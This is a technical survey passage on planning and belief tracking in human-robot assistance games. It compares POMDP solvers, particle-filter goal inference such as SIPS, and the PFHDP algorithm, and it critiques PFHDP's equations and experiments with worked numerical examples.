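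POMCP probably broke down where it did because the number of possible action sequences exceeded its 30,000 simulations. With four ingredients, each player has five actions, so the coordinator has 5² × 5 = 125 actions per round and 15,625 sequences over two rounds. With five ingredients, there are 46,656 sequences, so the search can't try each one even once. The adapted search has to consider only 1,296 sequences of joint actions for the same problem.

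Malik and colleagues also tested tree search on a rover game with a 5 × 5 map of Mars and four rocks. The human knows how valuable each type of rock is, and the rover doesn't. They take turns driving, and both receive the value of any rock they sample. The human chooses a whole route each turn, so she has 16 actions if a route is two steps, each in one of four directions. With only four possible lists of rock values, she would have 16⁴ = 65,536 decision rules. POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory (16 GB) as soon as the rover could take more than one step per turn. The adapted search found the optimal policy within two hours when both players could take two steps per turn.

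### Newer solvers

Faster general POMDP solvers have since replaced PBVI and POMCP. One of them, SARSOP, is a descendant of PBVI that plans before the game starts. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) notes that SARSOP is usually considered the best such solver for small and moderate problems, but that it needs an explicit model with all the probabilities. The graph search that the same paper introduces needs only a simulator. On a large laser-tag benchmark, it was the only solver planning before the game that could compete with those that plan during play.

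Among solvers that plan during play, DESPOT searches a fixed sample of possible futures, and HyP-DESPOT spreads that search over CPUs and GPUs. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) presents VOPP, which runs entirely on a GPU. POMCP needs up-to-date scores to choose each action, so parallel simulations keep waiting for each other. VOPP avoids this waiting by drawing actions at random, with better ones more likely, and can run 60,000 simulations at once. It builds on *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, whose error guarantee depends on the average sampling error. Most guarantees depend on the maximum error, which can be very large in branches that the search has hardly visited.

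Hoerger and colleagues tested the solvers on a game in which two rovers with 625 joint actions look for good rocks. These are the average discounted rewards for two planning times per step:

| Solver | 0.05 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 19.2 | 47.9 |
| DESPOT | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| POMCP | −9.7 | 6.7 |

VOPP also handled a version with 3,025 actions, on which the available implementations of the other three crashed. In another test, a simulated robot crossed a hall with 300 people, each either shy or curious. These traits were fixed and hidden from the robot, which learned from people's movements whether to head straight through or yell to make them back away. It reached the far side in every trial.

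In the crowd test, as in an assistance POMDP, people react according to a fixed rule and the robot infers something hidden about them. VOPP needs a simulator that produces the next observation from the hidden state and the robot's action, so it applies directly to a human with a fixed policy. For a pedagogic human, it would also need to estimate her action values for each θ, as the adapted POMCP does.

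### Choosing a method

A grid makes sense when there are two or three goals and the human's behaviour depends on the robot's belief in a complicated way. It is easy to program, and solving the same game on a finer grid shows whether the answer has converged.

Point-based methods suit games that the robot will play many times and whose probabilities the modeller can fully specify. The computation happens beforehand, so during play the robot only has to look up the best vector for its current belief. Pineau and colleagues solved problems with about a thousand states, and exploiting mixed observability can make larger problems solvable. A solver that computes upper and lower bounds is preferable, because the modeller can stop it once the gap between them is small enough.

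Tree search is better when there are too many states to list, or when the modeller has only a simulator and the robot has time to compute between actions. It can look far enough ahead only if there are few actions or enough simulations can run in parallel. A shallow search can do worse than a simple rule, so it is worth comparing the two before relying on the search.

In the previous section's five-round game with six recipes, the exact method over subsets of recipes doesn't work if the human makes mistakes. If her policy is fixed, PBVI is a good first choice. With 100 beliefs at each of the 295 combinations of round and kitchen, one pass of backups takes about 47 million vector comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If she plans around the robot's replies, trying every combination would mean checking 400 million options at each belief, so the solver should start from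 several sets of replies and improve the replies in each set one at a time.

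## Representing the robot's belief with particles

A robot that replans after every action has to update its belief during play. With six recipes, it can do this exactly by Bayes' rule, using six multiplications per action. The exact update becomes impractical if there are a million goals, or if computing the probability of one action under one goal requires a separate search. A particle filter instead approximates the full belief with a limited number of sampled hypotheses, called particles.

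### Updating the particles

In an assistance game, the filter goes through these steps:

1. Draw N values of θ from the prior and give each a weight of 1/N.
2. Move forward any part of a hypothesis that changes over time, such as the step the human has reached in her plan. θ itself stays the same.
3. When the human takes action a^H, multiply each weight by π_H(a^H | s, θ) and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
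4. Compute the effective sample size, 1 / Σ w², where the sum runs over the weights.
5. If it is below a threshold, such as N/2, resample: draw N new particles from the old ones with probabilities equal to their weights, then reset all weights to 1/N.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose four equally weighted particles stand for paella, soup, a sandwich and a salad, and the human reaches for rice. She does this with probability 0.7 if she wants paella and 0.1 if she wants any of the others. The new weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares sum to 0.52, so the effective sample size is 1/0.52, or about 1.9 out of 4. Equal weights would give 4, and one particle with all the weight would give 1.

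Since 1.9 is below 2, the filter resamples. Paella takes 2.8 of the four places on average. Each of the other dishes disappears with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so about two of the four dishes usually remain.

Resampling lets the robot focus its computation on likely goals, but it also loses goals by chance, so the filter resamples only when the effective sample size is low. Suppose 100 particles are split evenly between two recipes and the human's actions reveal nothing about which is right. If the filter resampled after every action, it would still lose one of the recipes, after about 140 actions on average.

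POMCP's own filter simulates a human action for each particle and keeps the particles whose simulated action matches the real one, without weighting them. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) points out that few particles match when there are many possible observations. If the robot observes something continuous, such as the path of a hand, none will match exactly, so the filter needs weights.

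### Goals that no particle holds

Particle filters often track something that moves, such as a vehicle. The filter simulates a slightly different movement for each copy of a particle, so the copies spread out again after resampling. Because a reward parameter doesn't change, copies of a goal stay identical, and resampling can't produce a goal that no particle already represents.

If there are K equally likely goals, the probability that J particles drawn from the prior all miss a given goal is (1 − 1/K)^J. With 100 particles and ten goals, this probability is about 1 in 38,000. With a million goals, the chance that at least one of the 100 particles has the right goal is only about 1 in 10,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million particles, which is more work than listing every goal once.

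The filter can also lose a goal it started with. In the earlier example of a human who wants a sandwich but reaches for tomatoes by mistake, the robot's belief in sandwich fell to about 0.10 and could recover later. If a filter with ten particles resamples at that point, it loses the sandwich goal with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Its belief in sandwich then stays at zero, even if the human repeatedly reaches for bread.

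The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because it measures only how evenly the weight is spread over the goals the filter has kept. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) demonstrates this with an item hidden in one of 32 boxes. An observation reveals the right box, and the filter gives every other box a likelihood of one in a million. With eight particles, 77% of runs had no particle in the right box. In those runs all eight weights were equal, so the effective sample size was at its maximum, and its average over all runs was 81% of the maximum.

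The average weight before rescaling is a better warning sign. In the runs that missed the box, it was one in a million. A low average can also mean that the model of the human is wrong, so the modeller can use it to detect a problem but not to identify the cause.

### Bringing goals back

One remedy is rejuvenation, which proposes changes to the particles after resampling. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses it in sequential inverse plan search (SIPS). SIPS models a person as a planner who searches for a limited time, carries out the partial plan she has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. Each particle contains a goal and a partial plan. The filter extends the plan only when the person's actions have reached the end of it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem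 for every goal in advance.

When the effective sample size gets too low, SIPS resamples the particles and then proposes a change to each one. The proposal either gives the particle a new goal, favouring goals that look close to being achieved in the current state, or keeps its goal and replans from around the time its plan stopped matching what the person did.

SIPS accepts or rejects each proposal by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which compares how well the old and new hypotheses explain the whole history. Suppose the two goals have equal prior probability and SIPS is equally likely to propose a switch in either direction. If the history has probability 0.001 under the old goal and 0.02 under the new one, SIPS always accepts the switch. It would accept the reverse switch with probability 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. This rule lets a lost goal return without favouring it more than the evidence justifies,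 but SIPS has to go back over all the earlier actions for each new goal it proposes.

In a test with 20 possible attacks on a computer network, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases after seeing three quarters of the actions. A baseline that tried to compute a full policy for each goal ranked it first in 5%, because the problem has about 10^30 states and the baseline's calculation didn't converge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used ten particles per goal, 200 in total, and no rejuvenation. With that many particles, a goal was very unlikely to be missing from the start, so the test supports the method of extending plans but provides no evidence about rejuvenation.

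A later version of SIPS generates new candidate goals after every action. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, tested it on a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown English word. After each move, a simple statistical model of spelling generates words that would complete one of the stacks. If a stack reads "ink", the model may generate "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on the "p" block, "pink" explains the person's moves poorly, and resampling tends to remove it.

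To correct for suggesting some words more often than others, the filter gives each new particle a weight equal to the probability of the word and the observed actions under the full model, divided by the probability of suggesting that word. Suppose two words have the same prior probability of 0.002 and explain the actions equally well, with likelihood 0.3. If the spelling model suggests one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.02, their weights are 0.003 and 0.03. The second word appears a tenth as often but has ten times the weight, so the two words get equal total weight on average.

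Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words. With 2 to 50 particles, the filter was about as accurate as exact inference over all of them, with a fraction of the computation. It also matched the guesses of 100 human participants slightly better than exact inference did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the filter's settings to match those guesses, so other settings might work better for a robot that needs the right answer.

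For this to work in a kitchen, the robot would need to know which ingredients commonly go together and have some chance of suggesting every possible recipe. Otherwise, a recipe missing from the particles could still never be added. Both versions of SIPS also assume that the human acts alone. They can track θ for a robot that treats the human's policy as fixed, but they don't model a human who chooses her actions to inform the robot.

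### Planning with a set of particles

A planner can treat the whole set of weighted particles as the state of an ordinary MDP. To simulate a round, it picks one particle at random according to the weights and uses it to generate a human action. It then moves all the particles forward and reweights each one by the likelihood of that action under that particle. Any MDP algorithm that needs only a simulator can solve the resulting problem.

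Lim and colleagues prove that, with enough particles, the best achievable values in this problem are close to those in the original POMDP. For C particles and D rounds, the probability that the error exceeds what the user allows is of order C^D · exp(−tC), where t is smaller when the user allows less error or when the Rényi divergence is large. The divergence here measures how far the evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability above the planner's probability of sampling it.

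The result does not remove the curse of dimensionality from assistance games. Although the number of states does not appear in the formula, the divergence can grow with the number of goals. With K equally likely goals, the planner samples each with probability 1/K, and the human's actions can raise the probability of one of them to 1, so the divergence can be as large as K.

The bound applies only if the number of particles, C, is greater than (4 · V_max · d / λ)², where V_max is the largest possible total reward, d is the limit on the divergence, and λ is the error allowed at each step of the calculation. With ten goals, a maximum reward of 1 and a λ of 0.1, it requires more than 160,000 particles, although an exact belief over ten goals is just a list of ten numbers. This is a worst case, and practical planners need far fewer particles, but the bound provides no evidence that a few hundred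 particles can represent a belief over a million goals.

The number of rounds is a bigger problem. The algorithm in the proof tries every robot action and samples C outcomes for each. With four actions, 100 particles and five rounds, its tree has about 400⁵ ≈ 10¹³ branches, and each ends in a set of 100 particles. Lim and colleagues use this algorithm only to prove the theorem. They propose Sparse-PFT for practical planning, which applies the usual tree search with exploration bonuses to sets of particles. Each simulated step takes about C times as much work as it would with a single particle.

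Sparse-PFT had one second of planning per decision in tests on five problems. In a submarine hunt, it scored 86.0, compared with 30.0 for POMCP, which handled the large number of possible observations poorly. Fewer than ten particles were enough for about the best result in the submarine hunt and in a game about finding one's position in the dark, but performance kept improving with more particles in three chasing games. These comparisons held the number of simulations fixed, so runs with more particles also used more computing time.

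To guarantee good decisions over a whole game, Lim and colleagues assume that the robot updates its belief exactly between decisions and draws fresh particles from it for each decision. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot whose particle filter no longer has any particles with the right goal. In their experiments, they tracked the real game with a separate filter that had more particles.

### Separating the sources of error

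Tan and Xu analyse an agent that must learn the probabilities of the POMDP while acting in it. Their algorithm, PF-MCTQ, divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, it fits a model to all the data so far and uses it until the period ends. After every action, it updates J particles and resamples them. To choose an action, it simulates N paths of d steps for each possible first action. At the end of each path, it estimates the remaining value with QMDP, a shortcut that assumes the hidden state will become known after one more action.

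Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with an optimal agent that knows the model. A proven bound on regret adds up four sources of error, which were also measured separately on a small problem. In that problem, an agent hears noisy evidence about which of two doors hides a tiger and must decide when to open one.

| Source of error | What reduces it | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the model | more rounds of experience | cumulative error grew as about T^0.57 over T rounds |
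| Particle filter | more particles | 0.144 with 8, 0.012 with 512 |
| Simulation | more simulations | 0.171 with 4, 0.015 with 512 |
| QMDP shortcut | looking further ahead | 0.314 at depth 0, 0.022 at depth 12 |

Only the learning error becomes negligible per round through experience alone. The other errors stay the same size per round unless the agent gets more computing time. The smallest settings that brought each of the three below 0.05 were 64 particles, 64 simulations and a depth of 9.

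This breakdown is more useful than the size of the bound. In the tiger problem, the theorem guarantees only that the particle error shrinks in proportion to J^(−1/37), so halving the error could take more than a hundred billion times as many particles. The measured error shrank as J^(−0.59), so about three times as many particles were enough to halve it.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to helping people, because the shortcut makes information seem worthless. Tan and Xu show this with a problem in which one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0, depending on a hidden context that rarely changes. A third action earns 0 and gives evidence about the context. The discount factor is 0.9, so an agent that always knew the context would earn a discounted total of 10.

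Suppose both contexts are equally likely. If the agent guesses, the shortcut estimates its total reward as 0.5 now plus 0.9 × 10 later, or 9.5. If it gathers evidence, the estimate is 0 + 9 = 9. Guessing always looks better because the shortcut assumes that the agent will learn the context whichever action it takes. But guessing reveals nothing about the context, so an agent that always guesses earns only 5.

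Looking further ahead helps, but only if the evidence is good enough. The scores here are average rewards per round, with later rounds discounted:

| How far the agent looks ahead | Evidence 65% accurate | Evidence 75% accurate | Evidence 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 or 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Depth 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.717 |
| Depth 3 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.717 |
| Best possible agent | 0.565 | 0.643 | 0.722 |

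These scores come from exact calculations. With a limited number of simulations, a deeper search can do worse because each branch gets fewer visits. With 256 simulations per action on the same kind of problem, PF-MCTQ earned a total of 5.06 at depth 1, 6.37 at depth 2 and 5.69 at depth 3, while the best possible agent earned 7.45. Tan and Xu used depth 0 in their experiments with neural networks, so that version has no incentive to take an action just for the information it provides.

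A robot that must pause or ask a question to learn what someone wants faces the same problem as this agent. The shortcut does less harm if the human's actions reveal her goal no matter what the robot does. Tan and Xu prove that, if the hidden context stays fixed, the estimate's bias is at most 2 · V_max · ρ, where ρ is the probability of still misidentifying the context. With a maximum reward of 1 and a 5% chance of misidentifying the goal, the bias is at most 0.1.

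Their main theorem doesn't cover an assistance game with a fixed θ. It requires that the hidden state always has at least some minimum positive probability of jumping to a new state, drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on the current one. These jumps make the filter's old errors fade. Someone who wants soup throughout the game has zero probability of jumping to wanting a sandwich, so the game doesn't meet this requirement.

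A modeller could satisfy the condition by building into the filter the assumption that the human picks a new goal with probability 0.05 in each round. This would also bring back missing goals. But the filter would then give too little weight to old evidence, since under this assumption the chance that she has kept the same goal for 20 rounds is only about 36%.

### When the human's policy depends on the robot's plan

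Both sets of guarantees assume a fixed observation model, in which the probability of each observation depends only on the hidden state and the agent's action. Lim and colleagues also assume the planner knows these probabilities. Tan and Xu's agent learns them, but the true probabilities never change. In an assistance game, the observation is the human's action, so the assumption holds if she follows a fixed policy. It fails if she changes her policy when the robot changes its plan, or if she adapts to what she thinks the robot believes.

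The coordinator's version of the game avoids this problem because the coordinator's action includes the human's decision rule. Lim and colleagues' theorem can therefore apply to the coordinator's version of the cooking game, although the large number of decision rules remains a problem. Tan and Xu's theorem can't apply, because it requires every observation to have a positive probability in every hidden state, and a decision rule gives most human actions a probability of 0.

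*Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) addresses the same difficulty in games between players with different aims. Its solver builds a tree in which each set of particles depends on everything all the players have seen and done, so the particles stay valid when the policies change. To get one player's belief, the solver combines all the histories that look the same to that player and weights them by how likely they are under the current policies.

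In an assistance game, only the human has seen θ, so this tree needs a separate branch for every goal. That is manageable for six recipes, but a million goals would again require sampling, and the sample could miss the human's actual goal. Becker and Sunberg's solver is for two opponents. Their error bounds cover games in which the players' interests partly or fully agree, but they describe these bounds as "extremely loose".

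A robot that tracks only θ can store the history and recompute the weights whenever it revises its model of the human. With 1,000 particles and 50 past actions, this requires computing 50,000 likelihoods, which is fast if each is a table lookup but slow if each requires planning. If the human changed her policy partway through, the robot should interpret her earlier actions under the old policy.

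Reweighting the particles can't restore goals that the filter has dropped. Suppose the robot assumes that the human prepares bread when she wants soup and waits when she wants a sandwich. She prepares bread, so the filter drops every sandwich particle. If the robot then learns that she prepares bread to signal that she wants a sandwich, all its remaining particles are wrong. The robot therefore needs to propose goals again whenever it changes its model of her, even if the effective sample size is high.

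## Tracking what the human thinks the robot believes

A human who picks actions partly to inform the robot needs to know what it already believes, and the methods so far assume that she does. If she has to guess, her guess is one more quantity hidden from the robot, which may need to know it to interpret her actions.

### When the human has to estimate the robot's belief

In the definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both players know the prior and see every state and action. Lazarski and Fisac point out that either player can then compute the robot's belief under any given human policy. For example, suppose the robot in the cooking game starts with a probability of 0.5 that the human wants a sandwich, and interprets her actions as though she were cooking alone. She can work out that preparing bread will raise this probability to 0.6.

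Now suppose the robot starts at 0.3, but she thinks it starts at 0.5. The robot prepares meat, she prepares bread, and its belief rises only to 0.39. She expects it to wait in the last round, but it adds tomatoes and ruins her sandwich. The robot's choice is evidence that its prior was below 0.4, but in a two-round game this evidence comes too late to help.

The human doesn't need to estimate the robot's belief if the robot's plan works at every belief, as some plans in the cooking game do when both players know the code. In longer games, an estimate can help her judge how much teaching is worthwhile. Suppose each signal uses up one of her turns and triples the robot's odds that she wants a sandwich. The robot needs one signal before it favours a sandwich if it starts with a probability of 0.3, and two if it starts with 0.2.

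Estimating beliefs can lead to an endless regress, in which the robot has a belief about θ, the human has a belief about the robot's belief, the robot has a belief about hers, and so on. The coordinator avoids this because both players run copies of the same plan. Fisac and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the human can work out the robot's belief, and they treat her errors as part of the randomness in her choices. Random errors tend to cancel out over many actions, but a wrong idea of the robot's prior can bias successive choices in the same direction.

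### How PFHDP works

Li and colleagues presented particle filter-based hierarchical dynamic programming (PFHDP) at the AAAI conference in 2026. The algorithm gives the human an explicit estimate of the robot's belief. "Hierarchical" refers to its two linked modules, one for each player, not to dividing a task into subtasks.

As in the game of Fisac and colleagues, the human sees the robot's action before choosing her own. Let b be the robot's belief about θ and b̂ the human's estimate of b. Both are lists with one probability for each possible θ. Her policy π_H has the same Boltzmann-rational form as in that game, but with b̂ in place of b.

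The robot's module chooses actions and updates b. The robot picks the action a^R that maximises

Σ Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ) · π_H(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ)

where the sum runs over her actions and over θ. After she acts, the robot updates b by Bayes' rule, in the same way as a pragmatic robot. Her actual choice depends on b̂, which the robot doesn't know, so it uses b in both steps.

The human's module maintains b̂ with a particle filter. Each particle is a complete belief that the robot might hold, such as "sandwich 0.3, soup 0.7", whereas a particle in the previous section represented a single goal. The filter updates each belief as the robot would and gives more weight to those that explain the robot's actions.

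PFHDP uses systematic resampling, which spreads the draws evenly. Suppose four particles have weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights, laid end to end, cover the line from 0 to 1, with boundaries at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The filter draws one random number between 0 and 0.25, say 0.2, and steps up from it by 0.25 to get the points 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95. Two points fall in the first particle's segment, one in the second's and one in the fourth's, so the filter keeps two copies of the first particle and drops the third. A particle with half the weight always gets exactly two of the four places, whereas four independent draws could miss it.

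The full algorithm has 14 lines:

1. Set the robot's belief b, the human's estimate b̂ and the starting state.
2. Draw N belief particles from a prior over what the robot might believe.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 11 for T rounds.
4. The robot chooses its action.
5. The human chooses hers, using b̂.
6. Both receive the reward, and the state changes.
7. Update every particle by Bayes' rule, using the previous round's actions.
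8. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability that a robot with that belief would have taken the action seen in line 4.
9. Resample the particles.
10. Update the robot's belief b.
11. Update the human's estimate b̂.
12. End the loop.
13. Take the θ with the highest probability in b as the human's preference.
14. Return the best robot policy for that θ.

The listing does not compute Q. An implementation has to calculate the Q values from the Bellman equation before either player can choose an action.

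The order of the steps also wastes information. The human sees the robot's action in line 4, but the filter doesn't use it until line 8, after she has acted. Her estimate is one action behind, because line 10 includes her latest action and line 7 doesn't. Moving lines 7 to 9 and line 11 between lines 4 and 5 would solve both problems.

Line 14 treats the most likely preference as certain, which is risky if its probability is only 0.6. Li and colleagues justify this step by requiring that the human's actions keep distinguishing her true preference from every other. If each action is twice as likely under the true preference as under another, ten actions multiply the odds in favor of the true one by 1,024. The odds don't change on average if she acts at random, however long the game lasts.

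### Problems with the equations

Li and colleagues justify using b in place of b̂ by pointing out that the two are equal once the algorithm has converged. But this assumes the result the algorithm is supposed to achieve. Before convergence, the robot can misread the human badly. Suppose she wants a sandwich and thinks the robot's belief in sandwich is 0.8, so she doesn't bother to signal. The belief is really 0.3, and the robot assumes she knows this. It expects her to signal with probability 0.9 if she wants a sandwich and 0.1 if she wants soup. When she doesn't signal, its belief in sandwich falls from 0.3 to about 0.05.

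The robot could do better if it knew what the human initially thought about its belief. Her filter uses only states and actions that both players see, so the robot could run a copy of it to compute b̂. It would then have to plan with both b and b̂, which would make the space of beliefs much larger.

Because of the substitution, the human's module also has no effect on the robot's decision rules, which are the same as those of Fisac and colleagues apart from a missing weight. A real person wouldn't run a particle filter, so PFHDP's robot would treat her much as Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic robot does. PFHDP mainly adds a different simulated human.

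The missing weight is b(θ). Fisac and colleagues multiply every term by it when the robot chooses an action. Suppose one meat and one bread are ready, one round is left, and the robot's belief in sandwich is 0.9. Waiting can only lead to a sandwich, and adding tomatoes can only lead to soup. If the human is equally reliable in both cases, the printed sum gives both actions the same score. With b(θ) included, waiting scores nine times as high as adding tomatoes.

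A more serious error affects the update of the human's estimate. Li and colleagues start from a rule of the form

b̂′(θ) ∝ P(a^R | θ, …) · b̂(θ)

and then replace the likelihood with an average over everything the robot might believe:

P(a^R | s, π_R) = Σ P(a^R | s, b, π_R) · P(b | history)

where the sum runs over possible robot beliefs. This average doesn't depend on θ, so it multiplies every entry of b̂ by the same number and cancels out when the entries are rescaled to add up to 1. An estimate of 0.6 for sandwich and 0.4 for soup stays the same whatever the robot does.

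For the update to have any effect, b̂ has to come from the particles themselves. The simplest choice is their weighted average:

b̂(θ) = Σ w_i · b_i(θ)

where b_i is the belief in particle i and w_i is its weight. Suppose two equally weighted particles put the robot's belief in sandwich at 0.2 and 0.8. If the robot waits, and would do so with probability 0.1 at the first belief and 0.9 at the second, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9 and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.74. The difference between b and b̂ shrinks in the published experiments, so the authors' program presumably does something like this.

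The average can still mislead her. If the robot's belief is either 0.1 or 0.9, the average may be 0.5, a belief the robot doesn't hold. She would do better to average the value of each of her actions over the particles, Σ w_i · Q(s, b_i, a^H, a^R; θ), and choose from the results. With 100 particles, this takes 100 lookups per action.

The weights cause another problem because the robot always takes its best action. Unless there are ties, a robot with a given belief takes each action with probability 1 or 0. In the kitchen with one round left, if the robot waits, the filter removes every particle below 0.5 and weights the rest equally, whether they are at 0.51 or 0.99. If no particle predicts the robot's action, all the weights are zero and the filter can't continue.

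To solve this, the human can assume that the robot is Boltzmann-rational too, as Lazarski and Fisac do for one of the simulated robots in their method. If the robot's β is 5 and it chooses only between waiting and tomatoes, then when the human sees it wait, a particle at 0.4 gets a weight of 0.27, one at 0.6 gets 0.73, and one at 0.9 gets 0.98. This model is wrong for a robot that never errs, but it keeps the filter from failing after one surprising action.

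PFHDP resamples in every round and, as with fixed goals, resampling can't restore a belief that the filter has lost. With only two recipes, a modeller could instead track 100 evenly spaced priors and never resample. An accurate grid for six recipes would need too many points, so it makes more sense to use particles and occasionally propose new priors.

### The PFHDP experiments

Li and colleagues tested PFHDP in two simulated worlds. In their version of ChefWorld, each player picks one ingredient per step, there is room for five ingredients, and completing the human's dish earns a reward of 1. In GridWorld, both players move around a square grid. Some points are worth +1 or −1 depending on the human's preferences, and the reward elsewhere depends on the distances to those points.

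The main runs used 100 particles, 200 steps, a discount of 0.9 and a β of 1. The authors repeated each experiment ten times and compared PFHDP with three other methods:

| Method | How it treats the human |
|---|---|
| ECIRL | as perfectly rational, using the tree search of Malik and colleagues |
| ECIRL-R | as sometimes making mistakes, but without an estimate of the robot's belief |
| oDec-AIRL | without an explicit model, learning from how several agents behave together |

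ECIRL is a weak baseline when the human makes mistakes, and Malik and colleagues had themselves tested robots that model her as Boltzmann-rational. ECIRL-R is the fairer baseline.

In ChefWorld, PFHDP gave the robot the highest belief in the true preference, followed by ECIRL-R, oDec-AIRL and ECIRL. It also earned the highest average reward in the larger versions, which had eight recipes and five ingredients or ten recipes and six ingredients. In GridWorld, the robot's estimates fluctuated more, but PFHDP again came closest to the true preferences. Li and colleagues compare averages over the ten runs and don't discuss margins of error, so the reliability of the smaller differences is hard to judge.

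The simulated human also differed between methods. She chose actions using the method's values for joint actions if it defined them, and otherwise used her own values and ignored the robot's actions. PFHDP therefore had a partner who behaved exactly as it assumed and was trying to teach the robot, while some of the other methods may have had a less helpful one. The results show that the two modules can work well together, but they are not evidence that people estimate a robot's belief in this way.

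A separate test in ChefWorld compared values of β over 500 steps. The robot started with a uniform belief and the human with a random estimate of it. The estimate matched the robot's belief after about 260 steps with a β of 1, about 140 with a β of 5, and about 80 with a β of 10. With a β of 0.5, the two never matched, because the human's actions were too random for the robot to learn much from them.

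At a β of 1, matching took longer than the 200 steps of the main runs. If those runs started with a similar mismatch, they ended before the human's estimate matched the robot's belief. Even 80 steps is a long time for someone making one dinner, so the method looks better suited to repeated work with the same preferences.

The two beliefs might also have come to match without the filter, because beliefs that start far apart end up close together if the human's actions keep revealing her preference. For example, after ten signals that each triple the odds, beliefs that started at 0.2 and 0.8 are both above 0.9999. Li and colleagues didn't compare the filter with a human who updates her first guess by Bayes' rule and ignores the robot's actions, so the test doesn't show how much the filter helps.

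With a β of 10, the human's estimate matched the robot's belief better than with a β of 5, but the robot identified her true preference less well. Li and colleagues conclude that matching beliefs don't guarantee that the robot has learned the right preference. They suggest that highly rational people's actions are less informative. This is surprising because the pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues succeeded more often as β increased.

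Substituting b for b̂ may explain the difference. Suppose the human has two actions, each worth 1 for one goal and 0 for the other. Seeing one of them multiplies the odds of the goal it serves by e^β, which is about 150 when β is 5 and 22,000 when β is 10. If the robot is wrong about what she thinks it believes, it may count an action as evidence for the wrong goal, and a larger β makes this mistake much harder to reverse. Rerunning the test with a robot that tracks b̂ would show whether this is the cause.

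### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Interactive POMDPs provide a general way to model such nested beliefs. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz describe them as POMDPs in which the hidden state includes a model of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs and preferences. At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about the other's level-0 beliefs, and so on up to a chosen limit. The agents can have conflicting aims, so the framework covers much more than assistance games.

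Each particle in the interactive particle filter contains a state of the world and a model of the other agent. To move a particle forward, the filter solves the other agent's planning problem to predict an action, then updates that agent's belief for each observation the agent might have received. If that belief is about another agent's beliefs, the filter updates it by calling itself one level down.

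For example, suppose two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, and each hears the correct side with probability 0.85. The first agent starts with two particles, one for each door, and in both of them the second agent's belief in the left door is 0.5. The second agent listens and may hear a growl on either side, so each particle splits into two. The first agent then hears a growl on the left and no sound of a door opening. These are the four particles after reweighting:

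| Tiger's door | Second agent's belief in left | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The first agent now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and with probability about 0.75 that the second agent also favours the left.

In an assistance game, the particles don't split, because both players see the same states and actions. The human is uncertain only about the robot's prior or how it interprets her. If the robot also had a camera whose images she couldn't see, each particle would split into one for each image the robot might have received.

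The computation required rises steeply with each level. With 100 particles per level, two levels need 10,000 particles and three need a million. On the computers of the time, one update of the tiger problem with 500 particles took 0.15 seconds at level 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at level 2.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove an error bound for planning at level 1, but it is loose. For two rounds of the tiger problem with 100 particles, the bound was 64.7 and the largest error they observed was 5.6. They couldn't find a useful bound for deeper nesting, because even a slightly wrong belief can make the filter predict a completely different action.

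Sampling fewer quantities reduces computation time. *Approximate State Estimation in Multiagent Settings with Continuous or Large Discrete State Spaces* (Doshi, 2007) uses particles only for the physical state and updates beliefs about the other agent almost exactly with Gaussian distributions. In a version of the tiger problem with continuous positions, this method took 51 seconds to reach the accuracy that the interactive particle filter reached in 151 seconds. It handles only one level of nesting and requires Gaussian priors.

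### A robot that tracks and corrects the human's estimate

A robot can also track what the human thinks it believes and tell her when she is wrong. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) points out that a robot's feedback can cause such mistakes by giving a false impression of what the robot knows or how it learns.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, tested this approach with people who taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. The learner kept beliefs about the rule and about what the teacher thought the learner knew. It also considered two possible biases in teachers, including expecting feedback that confirms what they are teaching. Callaghan et al. used an interactive POMDP only to update these beliefs and didn't solve it for a plan, which is the step that takes the most computation.

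When the learner detected a large enough mismatch, it said which part of the rule the teacher seemed to be teaching and which alternative it still considered possible. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to learn that the rule was about shape, but that fill was still possible. Two other learners also sometimes made two statements at a time, but neither could tell the teacher about a mismatch.

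The analysis covered 30 people, each of whom taught all three learners. After two-statement feedback, people chose more informative cards for the learner that tracked their beliefs than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others). But teaching it took no less time, people were no more confident in it, and many couldn't tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to show larger differences.

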